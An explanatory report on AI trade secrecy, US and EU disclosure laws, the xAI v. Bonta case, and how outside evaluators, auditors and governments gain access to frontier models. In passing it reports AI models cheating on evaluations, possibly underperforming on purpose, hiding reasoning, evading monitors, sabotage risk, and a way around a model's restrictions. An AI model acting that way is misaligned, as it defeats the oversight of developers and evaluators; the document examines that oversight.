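A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. In return, the inventor has to describe it well enough for someone skilled in the field to reproduce it, and patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. A trade secret requires no publication and has no time limit, but its owner can't stop a rival who discovers the same thing independently or works it out by studying a product bought on the open market.

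Secrecy suits AI companies better than patents. Training takes place in private data centres, so the owner of a patented training method would struggle to prove that a rival was using it. The method may also be out of date before the patent office grants the patent. US courts reject patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical ones, which makes many software patents doubtful. And a company can't patent a list of good data sources or a record of failed experiments. Google patented the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, but it also published the design in 2017, and OpenAI and others built products on it.

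One advantage of patents over secrecy for safety research is that scientists could read how a method works. But rivals would still need the owner's permission to use it, so a patent on a good safety method could keep it out of other companies' models.

Secrets are hard to keep when staff change jobs, and California does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI over trade secrets after eight employees left for OpenAI at around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case twice in 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, Lin held that asking a new recruit about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. Since companies can't rely on the courts to stop this kind of leak, they have a reason to tell each employee less. A safety researcher may then test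 a model while knowing little about how colleagues trained it.

### How copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure

Companies disclose less about their training data than about most other subjects. They want to keep good sources from rivals, and they also fear copyright lawsuits. An author who sues must show that the company copied their book, and a detailed list of sources could prove it. US courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company knowingly infringed, so a list revealing 1,000 such books could cost the company up to $150 million. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated books.

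Companies argue that training is "fair use", which needs no permission. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that a California judge accepted this argument from Meta, and that the 13 authors who had sued asked for permission to appeal because other rulings had diverged. In a lawsuit by music publishers over song lyrics, a judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. While the law remains unsettled, lawyers have good reason to advise companies to describe their data as vaguely as possible.

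Courts can demand more detail than any disclosure law does, but they don't always get it. In one copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, that it had used in training. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Even when companies hand over the details, judges often order the other side to keep them confidential. xAI cites one such order, in a case against OpenAI, as evidence that courts regard training data as commercially valuable.

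Much of what safety researchers want to know about training data would be of little use in a copyright case. For example, a company could report how much laboratory biology the data contained, or how much the data overlapped with its test questions, without naming any books.

### What the disclosure laws require

| Law | What companies must publish | What they may leave out | Who can challenge an omission |
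|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Trade secrets, and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The state Attorney General, by suing |
| California AB 2013, in force since January 2026 | A summary of training data on 12 topics | It has no trade-secret exception, but the summary need only be "high-level" | Probably the Attorney General, under a general law on unfair competition |
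| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | The state Attorney General, by suing |
| EU AI Act | A summary of training data on an official form | Details that would reveal trade secrets | The European Commission |
| EU code of practice, which companies may choose to sign | Shortened versions of safety frameworks and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce serious risks | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards | The European Commission, which receives the full versions |

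The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they test for catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and manage risks from models they use internally. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved.

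A company may redact these documents when "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years. But the law doesn't require the company to show anyone the original or set out a procedure for checking redactions. The Attorney General could presumably obtain the original in an investigation, and only the Attorney General can sue if the published version doesn't comply. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue even for a company just above the revenue threshold.

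California also receives some reports in confidence. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Larger developers also send the office summaries of their risk assessments for internal models, normally every three months. The public can't obtain either kind of report through a records request. The redaction rule covers only published documents, so it gives companies no right to black out passages in these reports. But each company writes its own summary, so it can leave a subject out.

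State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after they "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets and security. The law does not mention foreign governments. It also does not expressly allow officials to pass on the summaries about internal models, which would be among the most useful documents for anyone checking an agreement between companies or countries. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, with the companies' names removed.

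AB 2013 applies to developers of any size whose generative AI is available to Californians. They must describe their training data under 12 headings, including its sources or owners, its size, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work, and how they cleaned it. The law applies retroactively to models released since January 2022. It contains no penalties of its own, but a legislative analysis named California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce it (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

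New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act closely follows California's law. The law firm Davis Polk notes that redactions must be "necessary" and that companies must send summaries about internal models to the Department of Financial Services every three months. Companies must also report safety incidents within 72 hours. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act leaves out the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. A separate bill on the New York State Senate website would restore audits and let officials inspect the auditor's full report, while the public would get a summary without trade secrets. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes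 effect in January 2027 and will require annual outside audits from 2028.

The EU distinguishes more clearly between what the public sees and what officials see. Under the AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model has to publish a summary of its training data on an official form. It must name large public datasets and the websites that supplied the most text, but can give much less detail about data it licensed privately. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice send the Commission their safety frameworks and model reports, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

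### What companies have held back

SB 53 creates no register of redactions, so it is hard to tell how much companies have redacted. Companies also write the documents themselves, so one that describes a test in a single vague sentence can avoid redacting anything and does not have to explain what it left out.

The published data summaries show that a company can disclose little even when it redacts nothing. Popular AI found that OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into a few broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data (text or images that AI generated), and gives around 2018 as the start of data collection. xAI's summary is similarly broad. An illustrator could not use it to find out whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, learned from a particular drawing, nor could a scientist use it to check whether a model had seen their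 test questions.

### When forced disclosure becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Companies argue that a law requiring them to publish a trade secret is such a taking, because the secret is worthless once everyone knows it.

The Supreme Court accepted part of this argument in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data about its pesticides, and a 1978 law allowed the agency to disclose some of it. For the six years before that, the law had guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential. The Court held that Monsanto could reasonably rely on this guarantee, so disclosing data it submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the 1978 law, because it knew the terms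 when it chose to apply for permission to sell its products. The Court did not forbid disclosure of the older data, since Monsanto could seek compensation from the government.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court went further. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, and the state planned to publish them where this could reduce risks to public health. The court struck down the law. As Hattingh explains, it found that the companies could reasonably expect secrecy, even though nobody had promised it, because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret.

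Hattingh therefore worries that laws such as SB 53 could make stricter rules harder to pass later. A company that has redacted its trade secrets for ten years, as the law allowed, could argue that it had come to rely on this. The danger is real but probably smaller for AI than for tobacco. Under *Monsanto*, a legislature that changes the rules has a much stronger legal position on information that companies produce after the change. Few AI training methods stay valuable for more than a couple of years, whereas a cigarette recipe can for decades, so AI companies' secrets from before the change would soon matter less.

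### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it published what it called a limited disclosure that revealed no trade secrets. It then asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it during the case.

xAI claims that the sources and size of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. Its motion gives the example of legal data. Many developers probably use the courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious source might train a better model, and rivals would copy the idea as soon as they heard of it. xAI argues that consumers care about how well a model works, so only competitors would benefit from the details.

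xAI's more ambitious argument is that AB 2013 takes its property outright, because the owner of a trade secret has little besides the right to exclude others from it. Its more usual argument is that the law regulates the property so heavily that it amounts to a taking. To decide the second argument, a court weighs the economic harm to xAI, the law's purpose, and whether xAI could reasonably expect to keep the information secret.

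In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) knows of no case in which a company has won the first argument over a trade secret, and doubts the second as well. xAI could disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. It also began work in 2023, when nobody could be sure how governments would regulate AI, so it had little basis for expecting permanent secrecy. The law's weakest point is that it covers models released as far back as 2022. California can argue that companies accept its rules by choosing to do business there, but a company can't undo the release of an older model.

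xAI also objects that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that it is too vague because it never defines words such as "dataset".

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction. He accepted that datasets might be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described the industry in general and not its own practices. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals" in the order. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI had not claimed that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. The judge also noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

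xAI came closest to winning on free speech. It wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. Bernal thought the law probably concerned commercial speech, because it helps people choose between products, and applied an easier test. Under that test, California has to show that the law directly serves an important interest and demands no more than necessary. The judge did not yet have enough evidence on whether it demands too much. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the finding that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", which is too little for an injunction.

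xAI can repair its case on trade secrets by describing them precisely, and courts often let companies file such details under seal. If it can't identify a secret that a high-level summary would reveal, even privately to a judge, its claim is probably weak.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and Bernal paused the case until the appeal is over. xAI filed its opening brief in May. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes its description of the ruling as "flawed from top to bottom". xAI later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief supporting California, which argues that courts should be more relaxed about laws that give people accurate information about products. At the hearing on 18 November,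 Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and companies still have to comply with the law in the meantime.

The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get an injunction while the case continues. Still, Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, thinks the case could eventually weaken or invalidate transparency laws across the country. Hattingh expects SB 53 and the RAISE Act to be safer from legal challenge than AB 2013, because they address risks of mass death and let companies redact trade secrets. But companies can also use the trade-secret exemption to hide what the public most needs to know. A free-speech ruling against AB 2013 might also affect SB 53, because a company that can redact its secrets can still object that the state is forcing it to speak.

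### Two proposed limits on redaction

In 2025, while several states were still drafting their laws, Hattingh proposed two changes. The first was a public-interest exception that would bar companies from using trade secrecy to hide information people need to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. The second was a review procedure in which companies would send their redactions and reasons to the Attorney General, who could challenge them after giving the company a chance to respond. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and some state rules on fracking already let officials challenge trade secret claims. California's SB 53, as enacted, contains neither change.

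The main objection is that companies invest less when they can't keep the results to themselves. This is a strong argument for protecting training methods and data, which cost a great deal to develop and which the public seldom needs to understand a risk. It is weaker for safety tests, because a company that has to publish a new test still learns about its own model from it and loses only its lead over rivals. But some companies might develop fewer tests or avoid writing down what they found, so a public-interest exception would work better if the law also required certain tests, which SB 53 doesn't.

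Protecting security is a stronger reason not to publish a test than protecting investment, because a good test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons may contain instructions for making them. Hattingh's exception would still let companies redact material for public safety or national security. But a company that could no longer call a passage a trade secret might call it a security risk instead. Officials would need the power to review every kind of redaction, but Hattingh's proposal provides only for challenges to trade secrecy.

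Review creates its own security risk if companies have to send dangerous material to a state office that isn't equipped to protect it. Officials could avoid this by reading the most sensitive passages on the company's premises. They would also need technical help, since few lawyers can tell whether a paragraph about model training is commercially valuable.

Hattingh considers the public-interest exception more important, because companies would know early not to expect secrecy. But the review procedure seems the better place to start. A company that has redacted honestly loses no secrets under review, and without review each company would decide for itself whether the exception applied.

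### Confidentiality contracts and whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person able to point out what a document omits, but employees sign confidentiality agreements. xAI's terms describe every part of model development as confidential and forbid staff to disclose any of it publicly. In 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement.

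Since 2016, US federal law has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. This protection does not help an employee who has seen something dangerous but legal, which is common when few laws apply to AI.

SB 53 fills part of this gap. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for reporting it. Employees need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but do not have to show that the company broke a law. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates on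 the investigation, and inform directors and officers every quarter, except those accused in the report.

If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can also order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

The protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who notices during training that a model is evading its monitors may not qualify, and an outside contractor would not. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, but mainly to report violations of law. SB 53 may give them more violations to report, because it makes it illegal for a large developer to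 break its own safety framework. For example, if a company has promised to test every model for cyberattack skills before release and then skips the test, any employee can report this to the state.

SB 53 does not protect employees who disclose information to journalists, other AI companies or foreign governments. A tester who found a fault that rival models probably shared could safely tell the Attorney General but not the rivals' safety teams. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

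## Access for outside evaluators and governments

Disclosure laws let companies withhold trade secrets from the public, but an outside evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement can often see them. Evaluators usually accept limits on what they publish, so readers get their conclusions without all the supporting evidence. The reliability of those conclusions depends on what the evaluators saw and what the company could stop them from publishing.

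### What each level of access reveals

An evaluator needs access to the model, information about how the company built and tested it, and enough time to use both. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to the model into three types. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the replies, sometimes with the reasoning traces. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect all of the model's internal workings and retrain it.

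| What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can conclude | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The public version only | How the product behaves after release, with its safeguards on | Almost nothing that customers can't already see |
| Queries before release | Whether the model shows certain dangerous abilities, in time to delay it | How good the next product is and roughly when it will appear |
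| Reasoning traces | Whether a poor result means the model couldn't do the task, refused it or underperformed on purpose | Text that a rival could use for distillation |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got round its safeguards | A tool that would help a criminal who stole access to it |
| Some internal numbers (grey-box) | How likely the model is to give a rare but dangerous answer | Clues to the model's size and design |
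| Full internals and retraining (white-box) | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities | Much of the design, and the weights themselves if the company hands over a copy |
| Internal records and interviews | Whether the company's account of its training, tests and internal use is true | Training methods, data, computing power and plans |

Black-box tests are better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 replies. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but a product with millions of users would produce it regularly. In general, *n* harmless replies in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear.

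A company can give evaluators white-box access without handing over its model's weights, by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting evaluators run approved analyses through an interface. This still reveals some information, because evaluators can work out parts of the model's design from its output probabilities alone.

How long evaluators have access to a model matters as much as how deep that access is. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. With a month, evaluators can design tests for the particular model and repeat any that give strange results, but the company may have to delay the launch.

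The EU's code of practice asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three packages of access and information. The smallest combines black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update to an existing model. The middle one provides grey-box access and substantial information, for models clearly more capable than earlier ones. The largest provides white-box access and comprehensive information, for models that are much more capable than earlier ones or whose release depends on the evaluators' results.

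Even the largest access package may come too late if evaluators see only the finished model. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company uses and supervises a model internally, which nobody can discover by prompting the model. Apollo Research therefore wants "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with the same access as its employees.

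### The contract terms that decide independence

A contract first sets which models and questions the evaluators may examine. A company can agree to publish everything they find and still avoid embarrassment by excluding the most damaging subject.

Payment is the most familiar threat to independence, since an evaluator who depends on future fees has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors payment, in money or free use of its models, and never makes it depend on the results. Some assessors decline the money. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts access and free model use but takes no payment for its evaluations. An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on the company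 for access, without which it has much less to evaluate.

Confidentiality terms limit what evaluators may disclose. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts, which treat everything an unreleased model produces as confidential, along with any work the evaluators base on it. The restriction does not apply to models that OpenAI has released by the time the evaluators publish, so it causes little trouble when the launch is a week away. But if OpenAI kept a model for internal use because it was too dangerous to sell, evaluators working under these terms would need permission to tell anyone why. In one excerpt, confidentiality lasts two years for ordinary information, and for trade secrets it lasts as long as they remain secret.

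The contract may also let the company read a draft and correct mistakes, redact passages, or veto the whole report before publication. Redaction can work almost like a veto if the company removes the evidence that makes a conclusion believable. Evaluators can protect themselves by keeping the right to tell readers that the company removed something and whether it mattered. Apollo Research calls these "meta-transparency" rights.

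### How real arrangements compare

| Arrangement | What the evaluators saw | What the company could block or remove |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 | The model, its reasoning traces and OpenAI's answers to a list of questions | Any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, March and May 2026 | Versions of the reports without the public redactions, and other internal material | Passages in Anthropic's own published reports |
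| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, their traces and details of internal use | Any non-public information; a company could also drop out unannounced |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Much of what an employee can see | Non-public information, but not a whole report |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, from December 2026 | A few models, selected tests and many past transcripts | Non-public information, and all results about models OpenAI uses only internally |

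### METR's tests of OpenAI models

METR tested GPT-5 under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR's Lucas Sato later listed what had been removed: details of the questions OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some background on an interim report. Sato said none of the removals affected METR's conclusions or tone.

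The same terms applied when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR still defended a company's right to check for trade secrets. That seems right, but OpenAI could have protected its trade secrets with a right to remove specific technical details, without any power over conclusions.

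METR's verdict also relied partly on assurances from OpenAI. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it measured how long a task the model could complete, projected the trend forward six months, and concluded that the risk was low. This conclusion depended on several facts that METR couldn't observe. For example, OpenAI assured METR that it had not directly trained the model to hide its reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR listed these assurances, said it had not verified them, and assumed they were true.

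More access to a model does not always let evaluators measure it well. OpenAI gave METR reasoning traces from GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without the usual safeguards, but the model cheated so often that METR couldn't measure it reliably. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied.

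### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In published reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and it has let METR review unredacted versions of several of these reports. In March 2026 METR reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people relying on it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting arguments weak. It acknowledged that its confidence rested partly on the fact that the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. The review was a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning, but it came too late to influence the model's release.

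METR was more critical in May, when it found that part of Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had read five passages redacted from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions, according to METR. Anthropic then changed the report. METR published both its original review and an updated one, so readers could see its assessment before the changes. This is good practice because a company could otherwise fix a weak argument after hearing the criticism and publish only the approval.

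Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, shows how a redaction can change what readers believe. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the speedup might plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The published sentence was defensible, but only someone who had read both versions could have known that it was close to being wrong.

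### The four-company pilot

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI systems they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the procedure. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report, which the companies could read a week before publication but could not veto.

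Each company could leave the pilot at any time before it had approved any disclosure, and METR would not have announced the departure. This probably made it easier to recruit four competitors, since joining committed them to very little. But it also meant that a company with alarming results could have dropped out of the report without readers knowing.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected the report. It pushed back on redactions only when they seemed important, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to its argument. It stands by its conclusions. However, anyone drafting common rules for the four companies would want to know which is most careful, and would learn little about that from the report.

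### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR staff had begun working inside the company with "employee-like" access. The six staff members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some safety information would help criminals, and that some, such as facts about its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

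Three weeks later METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work began on 12 August and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. It drew on about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on computing, staffing and test scores. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

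METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions. Details of how a company doubled its pace would help rivals do the same, and close competitors who learn exactly where they stand may cut corners on safety. But the redactions mean readers must take METR's word for a figure that could affect how governments regulate AI. Anthropic could give the full version privately to a government office or a second evaluator, who could then check whether METR's conclusion follows from the evidence.

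Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

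Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank examiner's authority. An examiner works for a regulator that can issue orders and impose penalties, while METR can only publish or leave. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it is less convincing, since METR rejected some of the reasoning in Anthropic's February report and told readers how much Anthropic had redacted in November.

### OpenAI's four assessors

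On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ by assessor.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, gives the fullest account of an outside evaluator's access. For six weeks, Transluce's staff will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on every request for further access. Transluce takes no payment, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree about a redaction, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete findings.

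Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about it. This is a large omission because outsiders know least about internal models. The committee will at least see those results, though it belongs to the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish anything it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that a team had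 skipped a test, Apollo Research would have to find this in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo Research could say that it had. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of careless remarks, but it also makes frank conversations with employees less useful to the evaluators.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run but can't choose a different one. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work, and cites a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion.

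Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than Sam Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. But each of the four projects has a specific subject, and an evaluator with a narrow question and the right records may learn more in six weeks than one with unrestricted access. The more important test will come in early 2027, when OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access.

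### Government testing

The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute in 2023. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Both test frontier models, and they rely mainly on the companies' consent for access. OpenAI lists both among the bodies it works with.

Officials have some advantages over private evaluators. Those with security clearance can compare a model's answers about nuclear weapons with classified facts, which most private evaluators cannot legally see. US law also makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose, without authorisation, trade secrets they learn at work, so a company risks less by telling them how it trained a model. Officials' salaries also don't depend on the company's goodwill.

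Governments can act on what they find. In June 2026, Anthropic had to switch off Claude Fable 5 for everyone after US officials heard of a way around some of its restrictions. A company that expects this kind of response has a reason to show officials as little as possible. It has less to fear from an outside evaluator such as METR, which can embarrass it but has no power to give it orders.

The US government now asks companies for 30 days with a new model before release. That is about 21 working days, roughly four times as long as the UK institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The US government has not published the framework for access under Executive Order 14409, so outsiders can't tell which agencies read the test results, what happens if a model does badly, or whether testers receive versions without safeguards or only the finished product.

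This secrecy is hard to justify on commercial grounds, because publishing general rules for testing would reveal nothing about any company's models. The secrecy also makes international cooperation harder. If Britain or Japan doesn't know what an American test covers, it has little basis for accepting the result instead of running its own test, and companies may have to repeat the testing in each country.

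### Audit duties and levels of assurance

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state. Six companies have already voluntarily committed to hiring external auditors under the White House Accord. An audit is broader than a model test because the auditor also checks whether the company does what it claims.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. It describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how much confidence an audit deserves, whereas the access packages of Charnock and colleagues describe only what an evaluator receives.

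AAL-1 corresponds to current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI in general. Auditors at this level still rely heavily on what the company tells them, as METR did when it accepted OpenAI's assurances. AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the whole organisation. METR's work inside Anthropic, which used interviews and internal data, seems to be moving in this direction, but it covered one question rather than the whole company.

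AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. Under any agreement to limit AI development, a company or state that suspects a rival of hiding a training run needs that assurance. For now, auditors can make cheating harder to hide but can't rule it out.

Audits can also go out of date within days or weeks, as companies change their models and the software around them. An audit in Illinois each January would miss most of the changes made during the year. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding automated monitoring of the parts that change quickly, and a new review after a major release or serious incident. They also want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

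The companies would probably pay their own auditors, as they do for financial audits. To limit the pressure this puts on auditors, Brundage and colleagues would make them disclose their financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on staff who move between auditing and the industry. They also call for a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one for auditors of American listed companies. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain business from such a system but would also face much stricter rules than they do now.

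Illinois has until 2028 to find enough qualified auditors. If there are too few, companies may hire people who can check that a document exists but can't judge whether its argument is sound. METR had to make that kind of judgment to criticize Anthropic's February report.

### What access costs

Every evaluator who holds confidential information is another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used it to run up a large bill. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

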